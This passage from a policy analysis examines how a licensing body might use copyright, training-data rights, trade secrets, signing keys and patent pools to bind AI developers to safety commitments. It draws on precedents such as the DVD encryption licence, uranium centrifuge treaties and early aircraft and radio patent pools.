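The best argument for copyright in weights may be an analogy to compiled software. A programmer writes source code, and another program translates it into the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects the translated version even though no human wrote it directly. A developer could argue that training likewise turns human choices about data, architecture and goals into weights.

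The comparison with compiled software is imperfect, because compiling preserves what the programmer wrote, while training produces numbers that nobody chose. The comparison is closer where people have deliberately shaped a model's behaviour. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that researchers have trained models to adopt particular political viewpoints, and that developers can sometimes edit specific behaviours by hand. A court might protect those contributions, but they make up a small part of a large model.

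Contract law may serve a licensing body better than copyright. The Llama notices went to websites that had never negotiated with Meta, but the body would deal with a few large companies, each of which would sign an agreement before receiving the weights. The body could then sue any company that broke its agreement, whether or not copyright protected the weights.

Courts in parts of the United States refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying allowed by copyright law. A promise to test a model is arguably different, because it requires the developer to do something extra and does not restrict copying. Henderson and Lemley think courts are somewhat more likely to enforce terms about responsible use than terms that stop customers from competing, but they regard both as uncertain.

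They also doubt that private companies should have this power. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, because companies' restrictions on use can deter honest research and create something close to copyright in things nobody owns. A government-sponsored body with published safety terms might answer part of this objection, since it would have no product to shield from competition. But it would still be using ownership to impose rules that no legislature had passed.

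A legislature can also strengthen licences directly. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to label the content their systems generate and to use licences that forbid licensees from removing the labelling feature. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A similar law could require anyone who passes on a powerful model to pass on its safety duties too, so it would matter less whether copyright covers the model's weights.

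A frontier developer already has its own weights, so none of this would give it a reason to want the body's. It would sign the licence only if the body's model were substantially better or cheaper. As with CAITE, the licence might bind mainly smaller firms.

### Rights over training data

AI developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles, images and programs to train their models. If developers need permission for this, the owners of those works could ask for safety commitments in return. Otherwise, the owners can license only access to material that developers cannot get elsewhere.

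US law has not settled whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training models on them. The judge in Anthropic's case did not excuse the pirated copies the company had kept in its library. The judge in Meta's case thought authors with better evidence of harm to their market would often win. Earlier that year, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, July 2026) still described the issue as fiercely contested.

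The European Union gives copyright owners a clearer way to object to AI training on their work. Its 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A licensing body that owned a large archive could reserve its rights and permit training only for developers that accepted its safety terms.

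Withholding an archive would hurt a developer only if the archive were very large or very unusual. A developer that lost access to one newspaper could train on others with little effect on its model, and companies increasingly use text generated by other AI models. The body would therefore need rights from a great many owners. Ho and colleagues summarise work by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who finds that making so many agreements is prohibitively expensive. Large publishers may be able to negotiate their own licences, but individual authors would need some form of intervention.

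Samuelson considers schemes in which the law would make AI companies pay authors through a levy or a fixed fee. These schemes could defeat the purpose of a licensing body. If a developer could train on any work by paying the fee, the owner could no longer refuse permission to developers that declined safety tests. The law that created the fee would have to include the safety duties.

*The case for contextual copyleft*, by Grant Shanklin and colleagues, proposes a licence that would require anyone who trains a generative model on open-source code to apply the code's open-source terms to the model. The licence is meant to give programmers more control over how AI companies use their work, and to discourage "openwashing", in which a company advertises a model as open when it isn't really. A licensing body could use the same mechanism to attach safety duties to any model trained on its data.

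The mechanism depends on both unsettled copyright questions. If training is fair use, a developer can ignore the licence because it needs no permission. If training does need permission, the licence binds the developer that trained the model, but it may not bind people who later obtain the weights, because they would have copied the original data only if the model contains a copy of it.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Even on the Munich court's reasoning, a licensing body that claimed a model infringed its copyright would probably have to show that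 the model had memorised some of the body's data.

The licence's original purpose may also conflict with safety. Shanklin and colleagues accept that open-source AI carries a higher risk of misuse and consider additional regulation essential. A body worried about dangerous models would still pass duties along the chain but drop the requirement to release the model openly.

### Which assets are hardest to avoid

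For a frontier developer, the assets rank roughly as follows, from the hardest to avoid to the easiest:

1. **A patent on a method that improves training in general.** A developer has to find a substitute even if it discovered the method itself. The patent must survive in court, cover the main countries where developers train models, and have no cheap alternative, so few patents would qualify.
2. **Rights in a very large or unusual collection of training data.** A developer can train on other material, but its model may be worse in some fields. The body's position is stronger in the EU, where it can reserve its rights, than in the United States.
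3. **The weights of an advanced model.** Smaller firms may have no affordable replacement, whereas a frontier developer can use its own model. The body would depend mainly on contracts, which would not bind strangers who obtained a leaked copy.
4. **Copyright in source code.** The right is secure, but a developer can write a different program that does the same thing.
5. **A patent on using ordinary machine learning in a new field.** It would probably fail in a US court, and most general-purpose models would not infringe it anyway.
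6. **A published discovery with no human inventor.** Nobody can patent it, so any developer may use it without the body's permission.

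## Trade secrets and technical keys as the thing licensed

A discovery that nobody can patent may still be worth licensing if its owner keeps it secret. Trade secret law does not require a human inventor, so the body could use it to protect a training method that an AI system found by itself. Secrecy also makes unlicensed use harder than a patent does, because a developer can copy a method from a patent and hope the body never finds out, but cannot use a method it does not know. However, the body must share the secret with its licensees, any of which could leak it, and other developers may lawfully discover it on their own.

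### What counts as a trade secret

Under the United States Code, a trade secret can be any kind of technical information, including methods, designs and programs, as long as it is secret and valuable and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Model weights could therefore qualify even if copyright does not protect them.

Since 2016, the value test has depended on what people who could profit from the information know, rather than on what the public knows. A training method that every frontier developer already used would fail the test, even if nobody else had heard of it. The owner's precautions do not have to be perfect. According to the Ninth Circuit's model criminal jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, prosecutors do not have to prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret.

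Rivals may still discover the body's method independently or reverse engineer a product that reveals it, although a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

A developer that gets the secret from someone else is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the source stole it or broke a duty of confidence. The body could sue a rival that hired a licensee's engineer to get the method, but would struggle to sue anyone who picked up the method after it became common knowledge.

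### The DVD encryption licence

The DVD industry built a similar licensing scheme in the 1990s, with copy protection in place of AI safety. Film studios would not release films on DVD unless something stopped buyers from making perfect copies. According to the Supreme Court of California in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), Toshiba and Matsushita responded by developing the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on the disc. A player needs a secret master key and the CSS algorithm to unscramble it. Licensing began in October 1996, and the film, computer and electronics industries later set up the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) to run it.

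The association gave each manufacturer a master key and technical specifications. It charged an administrative fee but no royalty. The DVD CCA's *News Archive* lists the fee as $15,000 a year for most product categories from November 2000. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy v. Kaleidescape* (2009), the industries negotiated the standard licence over more than 100 meetings, and every manufacturer signed the same terms.

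The association's president, John Hoy, attached an early version of the licence to a court statement, Hoy (2000), in *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*. Its main demands were:

- **Secrecy.** A manufacturer had to store the most sensitive documents in a locked safe, in a room where authorised staff signed in and out. No more than three employees per product category could see the keys. A company that made chips for standalone players learned how to unscramble a film, but not how to scramble one.
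- **Product design.** Products had to follow the specifications, and software players had to hide the keys and the algorithm from their users. Manufacturers could sell certain components only to other licensees, and could not reverse engineer CSS.
- **Updates.** Each new product had to meet the current version of the specifications. Manufacturers had 18 months to make most changes, but usually only 60 days for an emergency change that needed no major redesign.
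- **Patents.** A manufacturer could not sue other licensees over any patent that they had to infringe in order to use CSS.
- **Penalties.** A material breach of confidentiality cost $1 million, which a court could reduce if the manufacturer reported the breach promptly. Film studios could also go to court themselves to stop a manufacturer that broke the rules.

The updating clause resembles the one that Vendrov and Kozak expected to deter developers from taking a safety licence. Electronics companies accepted the CSS clause because a DVD player that could not play the studios' films would have been almost worthless. CSS was a minor invention, and manufacturers valued it mostly because the studios encrypted their films with it.

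### How the DVD secret got out

The secret lasted about three years. On 6 October 1999, DeCSS, a program that could decrypt DVDs, appeared on a website that Hoy attributed to a Norwegian, Jon Johansen. Hoy tested the program to find out where its key had come from. It failed when he disabled the key belonging to Xing, a licensee that made a software player, and worked when he disabled every key except Xing's. He concluded that someone had reverse-engineered the Xing player.

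This one leak soon exposed the other licensees' keys. On 28 October, a programmer named Frank Stevenson posted a way to derive all 400 or so player keys from a single known key in five to ten minutes on an ordinary PC. Two days later he described an attack that needed no player key. The keys were only 40 bits long, which Hoy blamed on export laws that had banned longer ones.

Linux users also had a reason to break CSS. Nobody had taken a licence for that free operating system, so they could not play DVDs on their computers, and some of them organised a project to get around the encryption. Hoy said that the association would have licensed a Linux player on the usual terms, but those terms required secrecy, which is hard to combine with publishing source code. A body that licensed AI secrets would also find it hard to include open-source developers, who might then try to recreate what they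 could not license.

The association sued on 27 December 1999, after finding at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries that hosted or linked to DeCSS. The lawsuit helped spread the program. Protesters handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts. In January 2000 a judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing DeCSS, and one of them, Andrew Bunner, appealed.

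Bunner first argued that the order violated his right to free speech. The Supreme Court of California disagreed in 2003, but only on the assumption that trade secret law justified the order. It sent that question back to the California Court of Appeal, which ruled for Bunner in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). The court found that so many people had copied DeCSS before the lawsuit began that CSS had probably stopped being a secret, so an order against publishing it could no longer protect anything.

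The judges also saw little evidence that anyone had obtained the secret illegally. Reverse engineering is lawful by itself, and the association had not shown that the Norwegian programmer had agreed to an enforceable contract forbidding it. The decision did not finally settle whether CSS was a trade secret, and the association had dropped its case a month earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Says Net-Spread DVD Code Isn't Trade Secret* (2004).

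An AI licensing body whose secret leaked could still claim damages from the licensee or thief responsible. But no court could make the information secret again, and the judges in Bunner's case noted that an anonymous or penniless leaker can destroy a valuable secret and leave its owner unable to collect damages.

### What the Kaleidescape licence required

The CSS licensing scheme continued after the encryption was broken. Kaleidescape, a California start-up, took a CSS licence for a home cinema system that it began shipping in August 2003, almost four years after the leak. The system copied DVDs onto a server and played the films without the discs. Kaleidescape made customers promise to copy only DVDs they owned, but the system could not detect whether a disc was owned or rented.

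The association demanded in December 2003 that Kaleidescape stop selling the system, and sued a year later. It relied on the General Specifications, which in its view required the disc to be in the machine during playback. Kaleidescape, like every licensee, had signed the licence before seeing any of the confidential specifications. The association sent the company three sets after it signed, including the General Specifications, which the publicly available licence documents had not listed.

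Just before the trial in March 2007, Kaleidescape argued for the first time that the General Specifications were not part of the contract. The judge agreed, and so did not decide whether the system complied with them. Kaleidescape's later press release, *California Court Rules Against Consumers and Innovation in DVD Copy Control Trial*, described this result as a finding that its products complied with the licence, which was more than the judge had decided.

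The California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in 2009. Kaleidescape had promised to follow specifications that the association would provide later, including the General Specifications. After a second trial, a judge found in 2012 that the company had broken the licence by using CSS to make permanent copies, according to Residential Systems' *What Kaleidescape's DVD CCA Lawsuit Settlement Means to Dealers*. An appeal delayed the order to stop until the two sides settled. The settlement, announced in June 2014, let the company sell the disputed system until 29 November 2014 (Kaleidescape, 2014).

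The 2009 decision suggests that a court will hold a company to technical rules it had not seen when it signed. A licensing body could therefore send its licensees a confidential test for dangerous abilities after they had signed, if the licence clearly required them to follow it. The wording of the test would also matter. One clause in the General Specifications described CSS as "intended to prevent" casual copying, and Kaleidescape's expert testified that this expressed a purpose and did not tell manufacturers what to do. A developer could make the same argument about a clause that described a safety test as intended to prevent misuse.

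The delay is more worrying. Kaleidescape kept selling the system for almost eleven years after the association first objected. An AI developer could release many generations of models in that time.

The association also had the support of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids the sale of products designed to bypass copy protection. A manufacturer therefore could not build a player from the leaked code without legal risk. An AI body would have no comparable law to stop developers from using a training method that has become common knowledge.

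### Uranium centrifuges

Uranium enrichment shows how an owner can let customers benefit from a technology without teaching it to them. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors need. The same process, taken further, produces material for nuclear weapons, so governments have tried to share the benefits of centrifuges while keeping their designs secret.

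Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Their joint company, Urenco, sells enrichment as a service, so a power company can buy enriched uranium without handling a centrifuge. By the end of 2012 Urenco had nearly 30 per cent of the world market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

The three governments kept the most important decisions for themselves. Their treaty, the *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1971), has a joint committee decide whether to license the technology or export equipment outside the three countries. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The governments also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them, and to prevent the joint company from making weapons-grade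 uranium. Inspectors check that they keep these promises.

Later agreements extended the arrangement to plants in the United States. The Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and the French firm Areva own equally, controls the centrifuge know-how. For Areva's planned American plant, the company was to ship finished centrifuges from the Netherlands as "black boxes", without the knowledge needed to build more. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) adds several conditions for new American plants:

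- The plant operators may use the technology, and any uranium they enrich with it, only for peaceful purposes.
- Only people whom the national authorities have approved may see classified information.
- The United States may pass the technology back to the countries that supplied it, but not to anyone else.
- If classified information is lost, or someone discloses it without permission, the responsible agency must tell its counterpart without delay.

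A sealed machine hides its design from the customer, but not from the people who build it. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor on the centrifuge programme in the 1970s, and most accounts hold that he took designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later supplied other countries. Bannink, of the Laka Foundation, an anti-nuclear research centre, discusses the network in a report on Urenco. A licensing body would face a similar danger from its own staff and contractors, even if it never revealed the secret to a licensee.

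The body would also have weaker defences against leaks. Centrifuge designs are classified, so governments can vet everyone who sees them and prosecute anyone who leaks them. A body outside government could ask for prosecution under ordinary trade secret law, but could not itself classify a training method.

### Structured access to AI models

AI developers can keep a model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for such arrangements, which let people use an AI system while limiting what they can do with it and preventing them from altering or copying it. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface.

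Structured access relies on two types of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what purpose. If a company does not want its model to diagnose patients, it can train the model without medical texts or refuse customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing these limits. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to do things its developer deliberately prevented, so the developer may let users send it questions without giving them a copy.

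Shevlane argues that developers cannot get the same control by publishing some information and withholding the rest, because users will either know too little to run the technology or know enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users couldn't run the model until they found a substitute for the missing code online, after which they could use it however they liked.

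Published information also can't be taken back, and others can easily pass it on. The operator of an online model can watch how customers use it, and can immediately cut off anyone who breaks the rules or remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous, without asking a court to enforce a licence.

Shevlane leaves legal licences aside, but notes that developers could combine them with technical controls. He also suggests that someone other than the developer could decide who gets access. A licensing body could take that role and refuse access to any developer that had not accepted its safety commitments.

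### Three kinds of AI secret

The body could hold a secret algorithm, a model on its own servers or a signing key.

An algorithm would be the hardest to protect. Suppose the training method from the earlier example, which cuts computing costs by a third, were kept secret instead of patented. A developer's engineers would have to build it into their own software, fix its faults and adapt it to each new model. Far more than three people would probably need to understand it. If the developer later broke its safety commitments, the body could end the licence, but the engineers would still know the method. One programmer wrote about CSS in 1999 that coders "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains".

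The body could instead run the method on its own computers, so that developers never saw it. But a developer would then have to hand over its training data and its unfinished model, which are among its most valuable secrets. The body would also need enough computing power to train every licensee's models. Few frontier developers would likely accept this arrangement while they could train their models themselves.

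A finished model would be easier to protect, because licensees could use it without holding weights that they might leak. If the body owned a model that was unusually good at finding software bugs, it could keep the weights on its own servers and give licensees access over the internet. The licence might require each licensee to test its own models before release, and the body could cut off access for any developer that refused.

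A developer could still copy some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. The body could forbid this in the licence and look for suspicious patterns of use, but it might not catch a developer that spread its questions across many accounts. The body would also need to keep its model ahead of what frontier developers could build themselves, which would be expensive.

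A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to mark a file as approved. Only someone with the secret key can make the mark, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The body could test each new model and sign those that passed. Unlike the DVD association, it would never have to give its key to licensees, so none of them could leak it. A developer also could not realistically guess a modern key, because modern keys are much longer than the 40-bit keys in CSS.

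A signature has value only if somebody refuses to run models without one. The DVD keys mattered because the studios had encrypted their films. For AI, cloud computing companies or chip makers would have to impose a similar restriction, for instance by allowing large models to run only if the body had signed them. They would need a reason to turn away paying customers, and a developer with its own data centres could try to remove the check. If the body persuaded those companies to cooperate, or a government required them to, the key would give the body power over developers that had no interest in its inventions.

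### How long an AI secret lasts

An AI trade secret probably stays valuable for much less than the 20 years a patent lasts. CSS stayed secret for about three years, despite the locked safes and the million-dollar penalties. But its owners had to put the algorithm into products that anyone could buy and take apart. A training method would be less exposed, because customers see only the finished model. The main risks would be that staff take the method to new jobs or that competitors working on the same problem discover it themselves.

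Frontier developers work with similar AI systems towards similar goals, so several of them may find the same method independently. If one of them sold it to the body as a secret, the others would not need to sign the licence to use it.

An obscure training improvement might stay secret longer, since other developers may not think to look for it. Before buying a secret, the body would therefore need to judge how many other developers were working on the same problem.

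The body might speed up the rediscovery of a secret method by offering to license it. To attract developers, it would have to tell them roughly what the method achieves. If they learned that it cut training costs by a third, they would know that such a saving was possible and might assign their own researchers to look for a way to achieve it.

The sooner a developer expects to discover a secret method on its own, the less the body can demand for it. Suppose the method would save a developer $10 million a month, and the developer expects to find it independently in six months. Access is then worth about $60 million, and the developer would refuse safety commitments that cost more.

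However, the safety commitments can outlast the secret. Kaleidescape was still bound by its CSS licence in 2014, fifteen years after DeCSS appeared online. The Treaty of Almelo provides that its non-proliferation promises and inspections continue if a government withdraws, at least until the governments agree on replacements. A licensing body could require each developer to test its models for five years, even if the method stopped being secret. Before signing, the developer would weigh five years of testing against a few months' advantage, so the body could ask for only modest duties each year.

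## How the body could acquire its holdings

Frontier developers have little reason to give up methods that put them ahead of their competitors. The licensing body could instead pay for research, buy patents, accept gifts, persuade firms to pool what they own, or require licensees to share their improvements. A legislature could also force owners to sell.

Whichever route it takes, the body must be able to refuse permission to a developer that rejects its safety terms. It can do this if it owns a patent, or if it holds an exclusive licence with the right to grant sublicences. A non-exclusive licence is too weak, because the owner could still license the rejected developer directly.

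### Research paid for by the public

When the US government pays for research, it usually does not own the resulting inventions. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company that makes an invention with federal money can keep the patent, and the government receives a non-exclusive licence for its own use. Universities that own publicly funded patents can set their own licence terms, as Stanford did for recombinant DNA, but they do not have to include safety duties.

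The Act lets a funding agency restrict or remove the right to keep the patent in "exceptional circumstances", if the agency finds that this would better serve the Act's goals. In 2021, the Department of Energy used the exception to make recipients of its research money manufacture the resulting products mainly in the United States. An agency could try to use it to impose a safety licence or direct the patents to the licensing body. It might rely on the Act's stated goal of protecting the public against "unreasonable use" of inventions. Most of the other goals concern commercial use and competition, so a university would have grounds to appeal.

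Agencies also have "march-in" rights, which let them force an owner to license an invention to someone else, for example to meet a health or safety need. No agency used them in the Act's first 40 years. March-in rights would not help the body anyway, because they widen access to an invention and the body needs the power to restrict it.

If the body received a federal research grant to pass on to universities, the standard patent clause would also forbid it, as the main recipient, to demand rights in the universities' inventions as a condition of their subcontracts. The body could avoid this by employing researchers itself. Alternatively, an agency could use an "other transaction", a flexible type of research agreement that the Bayh-Dole Act does not cover.

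Funding research costs roughly what the research itself costs, since there is no existing owner to pay. But the Act applies only to inventions conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement. Frontier developers pay for most of their own research, so this route would miss their methods. It might still supply a useful method from a university, if the university applied for a patent in time. US law allows an application up to a year after publication, while European law generally requires one before publication.

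### Buying patents

To buy a patent, the body needs only the money and a written assignment from the owner. Buying is also the most direct way to get a method that a company developed privately, if the company will sell.

Past sales give a rough idea of the cost of buying patents. When the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel auctioned about 6,000 patents and applications in 2011, a group that included Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion, or about $750,000 per patent or application. In 2004, the software company Novell bought 39 patents from another bankrupt firm, Commerce One, for $15.5 million, or about $400,000 each.

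A single method that every developer wanted would cost far more than these averages. Suppose it would save each of five developers $100 million. The owner could collect up to $500 million by licensing it to all of them, and would not sell for much less unless it doubted that the patent would survive in court. If the owner were a frontier developer, it might ask for even more, because exclusive use of the method would let it undercut its rivals. It would probably also insist on a free licence with no safety duties, which would exempt one of the firms the body most wanted to bind.

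The body would pay lower prices to owners that do not train frontier models, such as universities and failed start-ups. Nortel and Commerce One sold their patents because they had gone bankrupt, and a bankrupt AI company might sell a method that it would never have sold while competing.

### Gifts and pledges

AI companies already give some technology to neutral organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which looks after shared software for AI agents, announced in October that it had ten projects after its first year, including new contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI. A company can gain from such a gift because its agents work with more products if other firms adopt the same software. It has no similar reason to donate a method that makes its own training cheaper. The body also could not demand safety commitments in return for open-source gifts, since anyone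 may already use them.

A company can instead keep its patents and pledge not to enforce them, as OpenAI did in October 2024. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'*, the pledge does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a patent claim, helps others do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

That last exception makes the pledge depend on conduct, and a similar pledge could be a cheap substitute for ownership. Several developers could each promise not to enforce their patents against firms that accept the body's safety commitments, and the body would certify which firms had accepted them. But a firm without a certificate would face a lawsuit only if one of the patent owners chose to sue, and an owner might well decide not to risk a countersuit for the sake of somebody else's safety programme.

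### Compulsory transfer

The US government's existing power over patented inventions covers only use by the government and its contractors. In *Curtiss-Wright Corp*, for example, the government paid $2 million in 1966 to settle two claims for past use of an aircraft company's patents and to obtain a licence. Such a licence would not let anyone forbid a private developer to use a training method.

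To give the licensing body ownership, Congress would need to authorise the condemnation of patents, a forced sale like those governments use to obtain land for roads. The Constitution requires just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Because compensation normally follows market value, compulsion would save the body little money. However, the owner could not refuse, so the body could acquire any frontier method that the government knew about.

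Congress went furthest with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it revoked existing ones and compensated their owners. Inventors had to report such inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, which could also buy other nuclear patents or take them by eminent domain. In 1953, the government paid $300,000 for a patent that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues held on slowing down neutrons.

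The Commission could also declare that a patent affected the public interest. Firms could then obtain a licence to use the invention for a reasonable royalty, even without the owner's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and allowed ordinary patents on civilian uses, but kept the ban on weapons patents. Congress expected compulsory licensing to be temporary, but repeatedly extended it until 1979.

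The reporting duty would be especially useful for AI, since a government cannot condemn a secret training method it does not know about. The nuclear precedent is a poor match in other ways. The government had paid for most of the important work through the Manhattan Project, so it had few private owners to compensate. It also controlled safety through permits for nuclear materials and facilities, and used its patent powers mainly to make inventions available.

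War has allowed governments to take patents much more cheaply. In 1919, the Alien Property Custodian, the US official in charge of enemy-owned property, sold several thousand German chemical patents for about $270,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new private corporation. The foundation had to license American companies on equal terms. The government later sued to undo the sale, arguing that the price was far too low, but the Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926.

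The Chemical Foundation resembles the proposed body in form, because it was a private organisation that held patents a government had obtained. But it got them cheaply only because their owners were enemies. Most frontier developers that a US body would want to reach are American companies, and courts would award them full value for their intellectual property.

### The aircraft and radio pools

The threat of compulsion may be enough for a government to acquire intellectual property. By 1917, lawsuits over patents belonging to the Wright and Curtiss companies were holding back American aircraft production as the country entered the First World War. In March, Congress set aside $1 million to acquire basic aircraft patents by purchase, condemnation, donation or other means.

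The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body, then proposed a pool. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee offered manufacturers a royalty of 1.25 per cent, while Wright-Martin, which owned the Wright patents, wanted 5 per cent. The manufacturers resisted at first, but the committee could threaten them with condemnation and promise large aircraft orders. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to the pool in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

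The result was the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which began work on 24 July 1917. The committee had planned an organisation independent of the government, according to the American Heritage Center's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association records, 1843-1979*, and the manufacturers were its shareholders. They paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Of this, $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss, until each had received $2 million, and the rest went to the association. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* adds that the pool soon held nearly 200 patents, which the government gained access to without separate negotiations or long court cases.

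Critics immediately called the association an illegal "Air Trust". The Attorney General concluded in October 1917 that the agreement was lawful, and the American Heritage Center notes that a series of congressional investigations found no wrongdoing. In 1972, however, the Justice Department sued the association and 20 of its current and former members. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association* (1972), a revised agreement from 1928 broke the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, in several ways:

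- Members had to license each other under every aircraft patent they owned or later acquired, so a company gained less by inventing something before its rivals.
- No member could buy rights from an outside inventor in a way that stopped other members from getting the same rights on the same terms. Inventors therefore could not play one manufacturer off against another.
- An arbitration board had the final say on whether a member deserved payment for its patent, and how much.

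The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ended *United States v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association* with a judgment on 12 November 1975, a date that appears on a supplementary order in the case. The members agreed to dissolve the association and cancel the agreement.

It is unclear whether the pool slowed research. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, finds little evidence that patents strongly influenced the pace of innovation in commercial aircraft. Many important advances came from small improvements that companies rarely patented, or from government-supported research. If patents mattered so little once the wartime deadlock was over, the pool probably could not have imposed heavy obligations on its members.

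The remedy the Justice Department requested is a greater concern for a body with safety terms. The department asked the court to make members grant "unrestricted, royalty-free licenses" to anyone interested in developing aircraft technology. If an AI pool lost a similar case, a court might order it to license its patents without safety commitments.

Radio followed a similar course. In 1919, the British-controlled Marconi company wanted to buy powerful transmitters from General Electric. US Navy officers feared that a foreign firm would dominate long-distance radio and urged General Electric not to sell. General Electric instead bought Marconi's American subsidiary and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's charter limited foreign ownership to 20 per cent, and a naval officer represented the government at its board meetings.

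The Navy also encouraged companies to license their patents to each other, because no single company had all the patents needed to make the best vacuum tubes, the components that amplified radio signals. By 1921, RCA, General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit had brought together about 2,000 patents and divided the business among themselves. For instance, General Electric and Westinghouse made radio sets for RCA to sell, while AT&T kept the telephone business.

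RCA later licensed rival manufacturers, but required them to buy the first set of tubes for each radio from RCA. A federal court blocked that term in 1928. The Justice Department sued the whole group in 1930, and a settlement two years later required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their stakes in RCA. The government had helped create both pools, but this did not protect either from competition law.

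The government's influence over aircraft manufacturers also depended on its orders, because the manufacturers had few other customers. AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public. Government contracts would still interest them, but probably not enough to make them give up their most valuable methods.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

AI companies started a patent-sharing group, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), in April 2026 without government pressure. Its five founders form the board. Block, a payments company, and Figma, which makes design software, are also members, and eBay and TD Bank joined as board observers. Scherer counts nine members, apparently including the observers.

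Each member lets the others use its patents on foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks) and on supporting software, including training software. The arrangement excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of a model. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties, and CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) notes that smaller companies may pay less.

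The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) announced at its launch that its members had filed or acquired over 33,000 patent families since 2019. A family is a group of patents on the same invention in different countries. The shared collection is smaller, because members share only the patents that cover foundation models. Using LexisNexis data, Scherer reports that about 4.3 per cent of IBM's patents would qualify, 3 per cent of Microsoft's and 1.7 per cent of Meta's.

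IBM would supply about 60.2 per cent of the qualifying patents and Microsoft 31.7 per cent. Anthropic would supply only 0.3 per cent, although 41 per cent of its small portfolio would qualify, so it would get access to a very large number of patents in return for very few. The pool would lose most of its value if IBM left, and IBM is not a leading developer of frontier models.

Scherer (2026), in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*, reported in late May that the SAIL foundation was still seeking members. OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Nvidia, Amazon and xAI were not members when it began. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Scherer that several top firms want to keep their technology to themselves because they are doing well. Linda Biel, who helps manage SAIL, had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with a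 history of ignoring intellectual property rights.

Neither the launch announcement nor CMS's account of the licence mentions a safety duty. SAIL bars companies on certain US government lists of restricted parties, so its members already accept that a pool can turn firms away for reasons of public policy. Members could amend their agreement to add a safety standard, but a company that rejected the standard could still ask IBM or Microsoft for a separate licence. CMS describes the SAIL licence as non-exclusive, non-transferable and non-sublicensable, so members cannot pass their rights on to a licensing body.

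SAIL could make it harder for a licensing body to buy useful patents, because selling a patent does not normally cancel the licences its owner has already granted. If IBM sold the body a training patent, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft would probably keep their permission to use the method, so the body could require safety commitments only from developers outside SAIL.

### The Open Invention Network

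SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network (OIN), which has protected open-source software from patent lawsuits since 2005. Some of OIN's early patents came from the Commerce One collection, which Novell had bought. Members promise not to enforce their patents against one another over a defined list of software, which included 5,181 packages in January 2026. A company can join without owning any patents. OIN has more than 4,100 members, who together own over three million patents and applications.

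A technical committee usually updates the list every 18 to 24 months, so members joined an arrangement whose scope would change. This only partly answers the updating problem in the safety copyleft proposal, because the updates mostly give members more protection, whereas a new safety test would give them more work. When the OIN introduced an annual fee for its latest update, it let existing members keep the older coverage for free and asked them to sign a new agreement for the newer coverage.

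The OIN was free for 20 years, which helped it grow. The largest companies now pay $24,000 a year for the new coverage, and companies with revenue below $10 million pay nothing. The OIN estimates that its licence could be worth $400,000 to $700,000 a year. The estimate is a sales argument, so the true value may be lower.

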